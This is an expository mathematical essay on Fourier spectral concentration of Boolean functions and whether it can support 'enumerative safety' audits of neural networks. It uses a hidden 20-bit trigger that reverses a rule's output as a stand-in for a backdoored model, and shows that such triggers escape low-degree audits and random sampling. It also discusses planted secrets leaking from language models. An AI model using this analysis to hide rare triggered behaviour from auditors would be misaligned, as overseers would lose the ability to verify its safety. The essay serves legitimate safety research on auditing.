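# Average-case spectral concentration and behaviour on rare inputs

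## Low-degree concentration and the safety claim built on it

Low-degree spectral concentration is a property of functions whose input variables each take one of two values. Any such function is a sum of interaction terms, each a number times the product of some of the variables. The function is concentrated at low degree when the terms that multiply many variables together contribute very little, on average over all possible inputs. Computer scientists have used this property since the early 1990s to design algorithms that learn functions from examples. It bears on AI safety because some researchers hope to vouch for a neural network's safety by listing everything it computes with, and low degree would make that list far shorter.

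### Writing a function as a sum of products

A Boolean function takes n inputs, each with one of two values, labelled −1 and 1 to keep the algebra simple. The output may be −1 or 1, or any real number. O'Donnell (2021), the standard textbook, uses the familiar example of voting rules throughout. In a two-candidate election, each ballot is an input and the winner is the output.

Take the majority vote of three bits, Maj₃, which returns whichever value occurs more often among x₁, x₂ and x₃. As a sum of products it is

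Maj₃(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

When all three votes are 1, the first three terms add up to 3/2 and the last subtracts ½, which leaves 1. When one vote is −1 and the other two are 1, the first three terms add up to ½. The triple product is −1, so the last term adds ½, and the total is 1. Flipping every vote changes the sign of every term, so the total is −1 for the other four inputs.

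The formula comes from a mechanical method, which O'Donnell's lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) work through for Maj₃. For each of the eight possible inputs, we write down a polynomial that equals 1 at that input and 0 at the other seven. For the input (−1, 1, −1), it is (1−x₁)/2 · (1+x₂)/2 · (1−x₃)/2. We then multiply each polynomial by the value of Maj₃ at its input, add up all eight products, and expand. No variable ends up squared, because the square of −1 or 1 is always 1.

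The same recipe works for any function f of n inputs, and the result is unique:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · x^S, summed over all sets S of inputs.

x^S is the product of the inputs in S, with the empty product equal to 1, and f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S. The degree of a term is the number of inputs in S, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its terms with non-zero coefficients. Maj₃ has degree 3. A function of n inputs has up to 2ⁿ terms, one for each set S.

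Each coefficient is the average of f(x) · x^S over all 2ⁿ inputs, weighted equally, so it measures how closely the output of f tracks the product x^S. In Maj₃, the first voter agrees with the outcome on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient on x₁ is (6 − 2)/8, or ½.

### Parseval's identity and the best approximation

Multiply two different terms together and average over all inputs. Any input that the two terms share appears squared and drops out, which leaves a product of the inputs that belong to only one of them. Over fair coin flips that product averages to zero. A term multiplied by itself is always 1. The terms therefore behave like perpendicular vectors of length one, and the theorem of Pythagoras carries over:

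E[f(x)²] = Σ f̂(S)²,

where E denotes the average over uniformly random inputs. This is Parseval's identity. The sum of squared coefficients over a group of terms is the squared weight of that group. If f only ever outputs −1 or 1, the left side is 1, so the squared weights of all the terms add up to 1 and one can speak of them as shares. Maj₃ has four coefficients of size ½, each with squared weight ¼. Three quarters of its weight lies at degree 1 and one quarter at degree 3. (The lecture notes print one half for each, a slip.)

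Now suppose that someone wants to replace f by a simpler function g that has no terms above degree d. Applying Parseval's identity to the difference f − g gives

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = Σ_{|S| ≤ d} (f̂(S) − ĝ(S))² + Σ_{|S| > d} f̂(S)².

The choice of g affects only the first sum, which is zero exactly when g has the same coefficients as f up to degree d. So the best mean-square approximation of degree at most d is the low-degree part of f, which is f with all terms above degree d removed. The mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the removed terms, the high-degree tail.

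Truncating Maj₃ at degree 1 leaves ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃). This equals 3/2 or −3/2 when the vote is unanimous and ½ or −½ otherwise, so it differs from Maj₃ by ½ at every input. The mean-square error is ¼, which is the squared coefficient of the dropped term x₁x₂x₃. The equal error at every input is specific to this example.

O'Donnell calls a function ε-concentrated on degree up to d when its terms above degree d have total squared weight at most ε. Feldman and Kothari (2013), in *Learning Coverage Functions and Private Release of Marginals*, include both this weight and the mean squared error of the low-degree part in their definition, since the two are equal. Bounding either one therefore bounds the other.

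Not every function has the property. The product of all n inputs has its whole weight at degree n, and no truncation captures any of it. Most Boolean functions, O'Donnell notes, do not have their weight concentrated on any small collection of terms at all. But many functions that people can describe briefly do:

- A decision tree with s leaves is ε-concentrated on degree up to log₂(s/ε). With 1,000 leaves and ε = 0.01 that is about 17, however many inputs the tree could have drawn on.
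- A formula that is an "or" of several "and" clauses, each with at most w inputs, is ε-concentrated up to a constant times w · log(1/ε). Lecomte and Tan (2021), in *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs*, start from this fact, which Mansour had used in 1992.
- The majority vote of n bits is ε-concentrated up to degree 9/ε², a bound that does not grow with n.

The result for majority rests on an argument about noise. If each input is flipped independently with a small probability δ, a term that multiplies many inputs is likely to have some of them flipped, which makes its sign close to random. A term with one or two inputs usually keeps its sign. A function whose output rarely changes under this noise therefore cannot have much weight on terms with many inputs. In O'Donnell's version, the squared weight above degree 1/δ is at most three times the probability that the noise changes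 the output. For majority on many inputs and small δ, that probability is at most √δ, so the squared weight above degree 1/δ is at most 3√δ.

Learning theorists value concentration because it reduces the number of terms they have to estimate. Their Low-Degree Algorithm estimates each coefficient up to degree d from random examples, adds up the estimated terms and predicts the sign of the sum. The number of terms up to degree d grows roughly like n^d, while the full expansion has 2ⁿ terms. With 1,000 inputs, there are 166,667,501 terms up to degree 3, and the number of terms in the full expansion has 302 digits.

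### Enumerative safety

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks from their internal parts. Its basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. Examples include curves and dog snouts in image models and particular famous people in language models. Networks appear to represent more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition, and it makes it hard to list all of a network's features.

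Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted grounds to believe that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought the most promising route was to enumerate all of its features. This would give them a "universal quantifier" over the units of the network's computation, so they could make claims about all of them, including about problems nobody had thought to look for. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, noted that machine learning ordinarily deals with expected values over a distribution, while a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case. He hoped that a complete set of features might offer something to enumerate over and so address all of a model's behaviour "in some sense", but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

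The approach became known as enumerative safety. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes it as listing every feature and concluding that the whole model is safe if each one is harmless and suited to the model's job. One would judge the model unsafe if any feature were harmful or had unknown behaviour.

Elhage and colleagues recognised from the start that a list of single features would not be enough. Any model that represents the world well has to represent deception, for example to follow the plot of a novel, so the absence of a deception feature is the wrong thing to look for. They suggested claiming instead that such features take no part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) supports their view, reporting features for unsafe code, bias, sycophancy, deception and power seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production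 language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers warned that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought a satisfactory analysis would probably need the circuits as well, and they had not shown that any of the features was useful for safety.

The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a more basic doubt. It accepts that weaker claims about features are probably true but rejects the strong claim, which is roughly that a network's computation breaks down entirely into features. If the essay is right, no list of features is complete, however good the tools become.

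Suppose a list of features does exist. The features' combined effects then matter. One feature might mark a request about a chemical process and another a demand for exact quantities. Neither is alarming alone, so an auditor would want to know what the model does when both are on. But n features have 2ⁿ combinations, and nobody can inspect them all.

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, applied the Fourier expansion to a version of this problem. They recorded each neuron in one layer of a trained network as on or off, and treated the computation from that layer to one output score as a Boolean function with real-valued outputs. Each Fourier coefficient then measures the joint contribution of one set of neurons. They pointed out that estimating the large coefficients is enough if the function's weight is sufficiently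 concentrated. They search for large coefficients at any degree by repeatedly splitting the collection of all sets and discarding the parts with little squared weight.

The standard formulas average over uniformly random inputs, but random on/off patterns reveal almost nothing about how a network operates on real data. Reing and colleagues therefore set the function to zero on every pattern outside the data. As a result, a large high-degree coefficient may reflect only inputs that duplicate one another. In a five-input example of theirs, a single input predicts the output on all four patterns that occur, yet the product of all five inputs has a coefficient just as large. They added a step to their search to filter out such cases.

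### From a short list to a safe model

If the features of a network are on/off inputs and its behaviour is a function of them, low-degree concentration seems to offer enumerative safety at a manageable price. The auditor would need to examine only small groups of features. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The auditor has listed every interaction among the features up to degree d.
2. The auditor has checked each of these interactions and found nothing harmful.
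3. All the remaining interactions together have squared weight at most ε, where ε is very small.
4. **Therefore the model is safe.** (This is the step under examination.)

Each premise is hard to satisfy. The first requires a complete set of features that on/off values describe fairly, although real features vary in strength. Reing and colleagues acknowledged that reducing activations to on and off could lose a great deal of information, though in their experiments every on/off pattern corresponded to a single activation vector. The second requires someone to recognise a harmful interaction by looking at it, and to consider how the terms add up, since the model's output is their sum. The third has to be tested by measuring trained language models, and the result may depend on which inputs one averages over.

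Even if an auditor establishes all three premises, the conclusion still needs justification. Premises 1 and 2 concern particular terms that someone has examined one by one. Premise 3 concerns terms that nobody has examined, and it limits only their average effect over a stated distribution of inputs. "Safe", as Elhage and colleagues and Olah meant it, means that the model never does certain things on any input. A good test case for moving from a limit on the average to a claim about every input is the majority vote of three bits, with its output flipped whenever 20 other bits match a fixed pattern. This rule is harmless and small enough to work out in full.

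## What a mean-square guarantee says about one input

Suppose premise 3 holds. An auditor knows that the terms of a function f above degree d have squared weight ε, and uses the low-degree part of f in its place. Let h(x) be the error at input x, which is the sum of the dropped terms at x. By Parseval's identity, the average of h(x)² over the 2ⁿ inputs is ε. This average limits how many inputs can have a large error, but it barely limits how large the error can be at any one input.

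### Counting the inputs with a large error

Let p be the fraction of inputs at which the error is at least t in size. These inputs contribute at least p·t² to the average of h², and the remaining inputs contribute zero or more. So p·t² cannot exceed ε, which gives

Pr[|h(x)| ≥ t] ≤ ε/t².

Markov's inequality, applied to the squared error, limits the fraction of inputs that can have a large error. If the mean squared error ε is 0.0001, at most 1% of inputs have an error of 0.1 or more, and at most 0.01% have an error of 1 or more.

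When f only outputs −1 or 1, an error of 1 is the natural threshold, because we predict f by rounding the low-degree part to its sign, and this sign can be wrong only where the low-degree part differs from f by at least 1. O'Donnell concludes that the sign disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs. That is a good result for a learning theorist, since a rule that predicts f correctly on 99.99% of random inputs is excellent.

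An auditor also cares which inputs make up the other 0.01%, but the inequality doesn't identify them. Feldman and Kothari met the same problem when studying how to release statistics about a private dataset. Each query asks what share of people have every attribute in some set, such as being a smoker and over 60. Most users want sets of only a few attributes, while a uniformly random set contains about half of all the attributes. Feldman and Kothari warn that the average error over uniformly random sets can therefore be "completely uninformative". With 30 attributes, there are 4,526 sets of three or fewer, out of more than a billion. A method could be off by 1, the largest possible error, on every one of those 4,526 sets and still have an average error of about 4 in a million.

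### The error at one input

All 2ⁿ inputs count equally in the average, so an error of size η at one input adds only η²/2ⁿ to it. That contribution cannot exceed ε, and so

|h(x)| ≤ 2^(n/2) · √ε.

This guarantees the right sign at x only when the right-hand side is below 1, which requires ε to be below 1/2ⁿ. For 23 inputs the squared weight must be under 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and for 100 inputs under 8 × 10⁻³¹. With 1,000 features, a small number for a language model, it must be under about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is too small for any sampling experiment to establish.

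The general bound can't be tightened much. If each of the N terms above degree d has a coefficient of size √(ε/N), with signs chosen to make every term positive at one input, then their total squared weight is ε, but they add up to √(Nε) at that input. When d is well below n/2, N is nearly 2ⁿ, so the error nearly reaches the general bound. An ordinary rule with outputs of −1 and 1 behaves in much the same way as this contrived function.

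### A majority vote with a trigger

The trigger example has 23 inputs. Three of them are votes, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and g is their majority, Maj₃. The other 20, y₁ to y₂₀, matter only when they match a fixed pattern a₁ to a₂₀. Let A(y) be 1 if all 20 bits match and 0 otherwise. The rule is

f(x, y) = g(x) · (1 − 2A(y)).

The factor in brackets is 1 when A is 0, so f returns the majority, and −1 when A is 1, so f returns the opposite. There are 2²³ = 8,388,608 inputs, and f differs from g on eight of them, one for each combination of votes with the pattern present. That is a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

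A equals 1 at a single setting of the 20 bits, so it is the same kind of polynomial that served to expand Maj₃, here a product of the 20 factors (1 + aᵢyᵢ)/2. Multiplying them out gives

A(y) = 2⁻²⁰ · Σ a^S y^S, summed over all sets S of the 20 bits,

where a^S is the product of the pattern bits in S. There are 2²⁰ terms, a little over a million, and every coefficient has size 2⁻²⁰, a little under a millionth. The squared weights add up to 2²⁰ · 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰. This is also the fraction of inputs on which A is 1, as Parseval's identity requires.

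Such small coefficients can still produce an output of 1 because all the terms have the same sign at one input. When y equals the pattern, every a^S y^S is a product of squares and equals 1, so a million terms of a millionth each add up to 1. If y differs from the pattern at bit j, adding j to any set that lacks it flips the sign of that set's term. The terms therefore cancel in pairs, and the total is 0.

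Truncating A at degree 3 keeps 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 terms. At the pattern, the truncated version equals 1,351/2²⁰, or about 0.0013, while the true value is 1. The truncated value rises slowly with the degree, reaching 0.41 at degree 9 and first exceeding one half at degree 10.

The truncation of f also fails on the trigger inputs. The difference f − g is −2gA, which has absolute value 2 on the eight trigger inputs and is 0 elsewhere, so its mean square is 4 · 2⁻²⁰, about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The low-degree part of f is the best mean-square approximation to f of degree at most 3, and g has degree 3, so the low-degree part has no more error than g. That error equals the squared weight of f above degree 3, which is therefore at most 4 · 2⁻²⁰.

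By Markov's inequality, the rounded low-degree part is wrong on at most 3.8 inputs in a million. The actual rate is about one in a million, and the errors occur on exactly the eight trigger inputs. If the pattern is present and all three votes are 1, the low-degree part gives 0.9994 and f gives −1.

The single-input bound for f is about 5.7, which is too loose to be useful, since the true error is about 2. The bound also grows as we add features that don't affect f. With 977 more of them, it is a number with 148 digits.

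When the four-step safety argument is applied to f, its premises hold on any reasonable reading. Of the 2,048 possible interactions up to degree 3, four have coefficients within a millionth of ½ or −½, and these are the terms of the majority vote. Another 630 have coefficients of size 2⁻²⁰, and the rest are zero. None of these terms looks like an instruction to reverse the result, and the unexamined terms have a squared weight below four millionths. But f still reverses every vote when the pattern appears, so the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Reversing a three-person vote is harmless, but the arithmetic would be the same if −1 and 1 stood for refusing and granting a dangerous request.

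### Adding absolute values instead of squares

Squaring the coefficients hides the trigger. A million coefficients of a millionth each add up to 1, but their squares are a trillionth each and add up to only a millionth.

The sum of the absolute values of a function's Fourier coefficients, Σ |f̂(S)|, is its spectral norm, or spectral L1 norm. Bellare (1991), in *The Spectral Norm of Finite Functions*, proves that a function's output never exceeds this sum in size. The reason is short. Each product x^S is −1 or 1, so no term can be larger than the absolute value of its coefficient, whatever the input. Applied to the dropped terms, this gives

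|h(x)| ≤ Σ_{|S| > d} |f̂(S)|, at every input x.

This guarantee holds uniformly over all inputs. For the trigger example, the two ways of adding up the terms above degree 3 compare as follows.

| Function | Squared weight above degree 3 | Absolute sum above degree 3 | Largest error at any input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pattern detector) | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.9987 | 0.9987 |
| f (majority with trigger) | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9994 | 1.9998 |

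The bound is exact for A, because all the dropped terms have the same sign at the pattern, but it is twice as large as necessary for f. The absolute values of Maj₃'s four terms sum to 2, but the terms can never all be positive at once, so Maj₃ never exceeds 1.

A small absolute sum also means that a short list of terms can approximate the function at every input. Bellare presents a proof of this theorem, which is due to Siu and Bruck. The proof draws terms at random, favouring those with larger coefficients, and shows that the average of some set of draws must be accurate at every input. For A, the same argument shows that fewer than 3,000 of the million terms, once reweighted, come within 0.1 of the true value at every input. Most of these terms involve around ten bits each, so an auditor who stops at degree 3 misses them.

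### Why samples do not reveal the absolute sum

An auditor who knew that the absolute values of the tail coefficients had a small sum could replace premise 3 with a much stronger one. But this sum is hard to estimate. Squared weight is an average over inputs, so the auditor can estimate it well from random inputs. The absolute sum is not such an average, and the obvious way to find it is to estimate the coefficients one at a time.

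O'Donnell shows that estimating one coefficient to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² random examples. Detecting a coefficient of 2⁻²⁰ therefore takes more than a trillion examples, about 130,000 times as many as f has inputs. The coefficient of f on x₁yⱼ is −aⱼ · 2⁻²⁰, so the signs of these 20 coefficients would be enough to determine the pattern. Evaluating f on all 8.4 million inputs would take far fewer evaluations, but neither method is possible for a function of 1,000 features.

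Rough estimates of the coefficients do not help, because their errors accumulate. With a million random examples, each estimate is typically off by about 0.001. Taking absolute values prevents these errors from cancelling, and over all 2²³ coefficients they add up to about 6,700. The true absolute sum is 2 for the plain majority vote and just under 6 for f, so the error is far larger than the difference between them.

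No method of analysis can distinguish f from g using a sample without a trigger input, because such a sample is equally consistent with both. Yet above degree 3 the absolute sum is nearly 4 for f and zero for g. A sample of a million random inputs has a 39% chance of missing the trigger. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor needs about 3.1 million.

Choosing the inputs deliberately helps little. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the number of queries needed to find a single "needle" among N points when every other point looks the same. Each failed query rules out only one point, so even the best strategy needs (N + 1)/2 queries on average. For a 20-bit pattern, that is about 524,000 queries, assuming the auditor already knows which 20 bits to vary.

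Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, shows that finding a hidden string of n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case. Angluin also shows that if an approximate answer is enough, the number of random examples needed grows only in proportion to n. A learner who has not seen the hidden string names any string not yet ruled out. The guess is probably wrong, but it counts as approximately correct because the mistake concerns strings that hardly ever occur.

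Similar misses occur with language models. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and recorded the response to every prompt in sets of 4,096, so they could judge smaller audits against a complete record. In 30 combinations of secret and model, at least one prompt leaked the secret. An audit of 256 randomly chosen prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of these combinations.

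Certifying that a model has no leaks is hard in general, even with access to its full description. Feng and Stiller prove that the problem is co-NP-complete for arbitrary deterministic models, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. They also identify restricted kinds of attention model that an efficient algorithm can certify.

### When the bound is far too large

For functions with a simple written form, the absolute sum can be bounded without sampling. O'Donnell shows that a decision tree with s leaves and outputs of −1 and 1 has an absolute sum of at most s. A tree for f can check the pattern one bit at a time and count the votes at each of its 21 exits. This tree has 126 leaves, so the absolute sum of f is at most 126. Lecomte and Tan bound the absolute sum at each degree from the structure of a formula built from "and" clauses. But these methods require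 the tree or the formula, and anyone who has one for f can read the trigger directly from it.

Even an exact absolute sum may be too large to be useful. For functions of n inputs that output −1 or 1, it can be as large as 2^(n/2), and Bellare describes a simple function that reaches this limit. The function divides its inputs into pairs and outputs −1 when an odd number of pairs have both inputs on. With 20 inputs, its absolute sum is 1,024. Bellare adds that most Boolean functions have large absolute sums.

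Majority is a more troubling case because it has no hidden behaviour on rare inputs and is concentrated at low degree however many voters there are. But Bellare proves that its absolute sum grows exponentially with the number of voters. With 100 voters, the terms of degree 50 alone have an absolute sum above ten trillion, yet truncating the function at degree 1 leaves an error below 10 at every input. *Spectral Norm of Symmetric Functions* (2012) proves exponential growth for many other rules that depend only on how many inputs are on.

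A large absolute sum is poor evidence of a trigger, because it may come from fine detail with little effect on the output. According to *Spectral Norm, Economical Sieve, and Linear Invariance Testing of Boolean Functions* (2023), the absolute sums of a function and a close approximation to it can differ by an arbitrarily large amount.

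## Why rare behaviour has high degree, and when a small tail is harmless

The trigger rule reverses a vote on about one input in a million, using terms that multiply many input variables together. Any rule that differs from a simple one on very few inputs needs such terms, because a low-degree polynomial cannot be non-zero on only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ inputs. For an auditor, a small tail is therefore much better evidence of safety if the whole function, tail included, has low degree.

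### Low degree makes a deviation common

If a polynomial f of degree at most d is non-zero at any of the 2ⁿ inputs, then it is non-zero on at least a fraction 2⁻ᵈ of them. This is a version of the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, and O'Donnell suggests proving it by induction on n.

With no inputs, f is a non-zero constant and the claim holds. Assume that it holds for n − 1 inputs, and separate the terms of f that contain the last input from those that don't:

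f = q + xₙ · r.

Here q and r depend only on the first n − 1 inputs, q has degree at most d, and r has degree at most d − 1. The function f equals q + r on the half of the inputs where xₙ = 1, and q − r on the other half.

- If neither q + r nor q − r is zero throughout, each is non-zero on at least 2⁻ᵈ of its half. Together that makes at least 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs.
- If one of them is zero throughout, say q − r, then q = r and the other is 2r. Its degree is at most d − 1, so it is non-zero on at least 2⁻⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾ of its half, which is 2⁻ᵈ of all inputs.

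The 20-bit pattern detector attains this limit, with degree 20 and a non-zero value on exactly 2⁻²⁰ of inputs.

Let g be the rule an auditor believes a model follows, and f the rule it really follows. If they differ on a fraction p of inputs, f − g has degree at least log₂(1/p). If g has low degree, the high-degree terms must come from f. A deviation on one input in a million needs degree at least 20, and a deviation on one in a billion needs at least 30. Two different functions of degree at most 3 disagree on at least an eighth of all inputs, so interactions of up to three features cannot describe a rare exception exactly.

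The lemma also limits how rarely a single input bit can matter. Ambainis and de Wolf (2012), in *How Low Can Approximate Degree and Quantum Query Complexity be*, retell an argument by Nisan and Szegedy that applies the lemma to the difference between f(x) and the value of f after one bit is flipped. If f has degree D, flipping any bit that f depends on changes the output on at least a 2⁻ᴰ fraction of inputs. For functions with outputs of −1 and 1, O'Donnell improves this bound to 2¹⁻ᴰ and deduces that f depends on at most D · 2ᴰ⁻¹ input bits. A two-valued function of degree 5 therefore depends on at most 80 input bits, however many are available.

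All of this concerns exact degree. The OR of n bits has exact degree n, and each bit affects the output only when all the others are 0. Yet Ambainis and de Wolf note that a polynomial of degree around √n comes within 1/3 of OR at every input.

Many low-degree polynomials are non-zero far more often than the lemma requires. Meka, Nguyen and Vu (2015), in *Anti-Concentration for Polynomials of Independent Random Variables*, study polynomials of degree d in which r non-overlapping groups of d inputs each have a coefficient of size 1 or more. For fixed d, the value lands in any given interval of length 1 with probability at most 1/√r, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of r. With many such groups, the polynomial is therefore non-zero on almost every input. This no longer holds in general when d reaches log₂ r. Their example is a sum of 2ᵈ pattern detectors, each with its own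 d bits, which is zero on about 37% of inputs for large d.

### Almost all of the weight lies in the tail

A deviation of degree 20 could still, in principle, have most of its squared weight on terms with two or three inputs, where an auditor would notice it. The level-k inequality rules this out for rare events. Take a set of inputs with probability α, and the function that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. Its total squared weight is α, by Parseval's identity. Its squared weight up to degree k is at most

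((2e/k) · ln(1/α))ᵏ · α²,

for any whole number k from 1 to 2 ln(1/α).

For a set of probability α = 2⁻²⁰, ln(1/α) is about 13.86. At k = 3 the bracket is about 25.1, and its cube is about 15,900. Multiplying by α gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of the set's weight at degree at most 3. The exact share for a 20-bit pattern is 1,351/2²⁰, or about 0.13%.

The limit loosens quickly as the degree rises. For the same α, it is 12% at degree 4 and 74% at degree 5, although the pattern's true share at degree 5 is only 2.1%. Above degree 5, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless. At degree 3, it is about 0.005% for an event with probability one in a billion, but it is useless for an event with probability one in a thousand.

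O'Donnell proves the inequality by drawing a random input x and making a noisy copy y, keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise redrawing it at random. The probability that x and y both lie in the set equals the sum of the set's squared coefficients, each multiplied by ρ to the power of its degree. A theorem on small sets shows that this probability is at most α^(2/(1+ρ)). Each squared coefficient of degree at most k is multiplied by at least ρᵏ, so these squared coefficients sum to at most ρ⁻ᵏ · α^(2/(1+ρ)). Choosing ρ = k/(2 ln(1/α)) gives the formula.

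The theorem on small sets reflects how easily noise moves an input out of a rare event. In the example above, ρ is about 0.11. If x matches the 20-bit pattern, its noisy copy matches with probability about 7 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for a fresh random input.

The noise argument depends only on the size of the outputs, so it also covers deviations that are positive on some inputs and negative on others, as in the trigger rule. *Fourier level inequalities on the discrete cube* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work has extended such inequalities to other input distributions, for sets that meet additional conditions.

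At degree 1, no rare set can have much more weight than a fixed pattern of the same rarity. Chang and colleagues give the sharper limit 2α² ln(1/α) for the weight at exactly degree 1. For α = 2⁻²⁰, this limit is 26 millionths of the set's total weight, and the 20-bit pattern has 19 millionths.

*On Average Distance, Level-1 Fourier Weight, and Chang's Lemma* (Yu, 2025) shows that Hamming balls approach the maximum degree-1 weight when α is small and the number of input bits grows. A Hamming ball contains every input that differs from a chosen one in at most a fixed number of bits. With many input bits, a ball of probability 2⁻²⁰ has about 0.0023% of its weight at degree 1 and about 0.21% up to degree 3.

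So rare behaviour of any shape barely changes the low-degree terms, and it also adds little to the tail. Reversing the output of a rule of degree at most 3 on a fraction p of inputs produces a rule with squared weight of at most 4p above degree 3. An auditor who accepts a tail of 1% would therefore accept a reversal on any set of inputs making up 0.25% of the total, or one input in 400.

### Different functions with the same low-degree coefficients

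Better measurement of the low-degree coefficients would not solve this problem, since even their exact values can leave the function undetermined. Chen (2026), in *Low-Degree Fourier Threshold for Random Boolean Functions*, settles how often this happens when every output is an independent coin flip. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, some other two-valued function has exactly the same coefficients at every degree up to

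n/2 − √((n/2)(ln n + ω)),

where ω is any quantity that grows without limit, however slowly. Slightly above n/2 the situation reverses, and the coefficients almost always determine the function.

A counting argument shows that low-degree coefficients don't uniquely determine most two-valued functions. Each coefficient is a sum of 2ⁿ signs divided by 2ⁿ, so it has at most 2ⁿ + 1 possible values. With 23 inputs, there are 2,048 coefficients up to degree 3, which allow about 2⁴⁷¹⁰⁴ different lists of values. There are 2⁸³⁸⁸⁶⁰⁸ two-valued functions, so only a tiny fraction of them can have a list that no other function shares. With 1,000 inputs, the same argument works up to degree 450.

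Chen shows that, above the threshold, the truncated function almost always differs from the true one by less than 1 at every input. It then has the right sign everywhere, and the true function is the only one with outputs between −1 and 1 that has the coefficients kept in the truncation. For 1,000 inputs, degree 566 is enough.

Random functions are a poor model of trained networks, which are highly structured. Chen points to a 1961 result by Chow about threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a cut-off. Chow showed that the coefficients at degrees 0 and 1 completely determine such a function. The majority vote of three bits is a threshold function, so no other two-valued function has exactly its average and its three single-vote coefficients. But an auditor has only estimates, which are too rough to tell the trigger rule's single-vote coefficients from those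 of the plain majority.

Structure does not always help, even when the coefficients are exact. For example, two rules could extend the trigger example with four more bits, z₁ to z₄. Both return the majority when the pattern is absent. When it is present, one returns z₁z₂z₃z₄ and the other returns −z₁z₂z₃z₄. Their difference is 2A · z₁z₂z₃z₄, and every term in its expansion contains all four new bits. The two rules therefore have the same coefficients up to degree 3, but give opposite outputs whenever the pattern appears. Each has less than four millionths of its squared weight above degree 3.

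### When the whole function has low degree

Suppose we have a proof that f has degree at most D, so the tail runs only from degree d + 1 to D. If the auditor's rule g also has degree at most D, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, any disagreement covers at least 2⁻ᴰ of inputs. For D = 5, a test on 95 random inputs has at least a 95% chance of finding a disagreement if there is one.

When outputs are real numbers, a disagreement may be common but usually tiny, so the auditor needs to know how often it is large. The relevant tool is hypercontractivity, a family of inequalities showing that a low-degree polynomial cannot have spikes far above its typical size. Let h be the tail, with squared weight ε. For any q of at least 2,

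(E|h|^q)^(1/q) ≤ (q − 1)^(D/2) · √ε.

A high power such as |h|¹⁰ gives great emphasis to the largest values, so a limit on its average restricts rare spikes much more than a limit on the mean square does. Markov's inequality applied to |h|^q, with q = t^(2/D)/e, gives

Pr[|h| ≥ t√ε] ≤ exp(−(D/2e) · t^(2/D)), for t ≥ (2e)^(D/2).

The restriction on t comes from requiring q to be at least 2. O'Donnell proves the bound this way, as do Ambainis and de Wolf.

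The table applies it to errors of size 1 or more when D = 5 and compares the result with the limit ε that Markov's inequality gives for any function.

| Squared weight of the tail | Limit without a degree bound | Hypercontractive limit for D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴⁰ |

At 10⁻⁴ the hypercontractive limit is worse than the elementary one, and at 10⁻⁶ it is only about twice as good. Below that it improves extremely fast.

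The bound's range shrinks just as fast when D grows. For errors of size 1, the bound applies when ε is below about 2 × 10⁻⁴ if D = 5, but only below 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ if D = 20. The trigger rule has degree 23, which requires a tail below about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Its actual tail is nearly 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the bound does not apply.

For a guarantee at every input, it is better to count the terms in the tail, because N terms add up to at most √(Nε). A degree limit of D reduces N. With 1,000 features and D = 5, N is about 8.3 trillion, so the error stays under 1 at every input if ε is below 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. Without the degree limit, the same guarantee would require ε below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

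The degree limit also makes it possible to measure a squared weight as small as 10⁻¹³. Setting q = 4 in the hypercontractive inequality shows that the average of h⁴ is at most 9ᴰ · ε². Rare large values therefore cannot dominate the mean square, and a sample average becomes reliable. If f and a surrogate g both have degree at most 5, about six million random inputs are typically enough to estimate their mean squared difference to within 10%, however small it is.

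### Two-valued functions of low degree

The result is stronger when f has degree at most D and outputs only −1 or 1. Every Fourier coefficient is then an integer multiple of 2¹⁻ᴰ.

To see why, we can write f as a polynomial in the variables yᵢ = (1 − xᵢ)/2, which are 0 or 1. The coefficient of f on a product of k of the yᵢ is a sum of 2ᵏ outputs of f, some with a minus sign. Each output is odd, so for k ≥ 1 this sum is even. Substituting (1 − xᵢ)/2 back turns a product of k of the yᵢ into 2⁻ᵏ times a signed sum of products of the xᵢ, so each contribution to a Fourier coefficient is an even integer divided by 2ᵏ. Changing variables does not change the degree, so k is at most D, and these contributions are all multiples of 2¹⁻ᴰ. The constant term contributes −1 or 1, which is also a multiple of 2¹⁻ᴰ.

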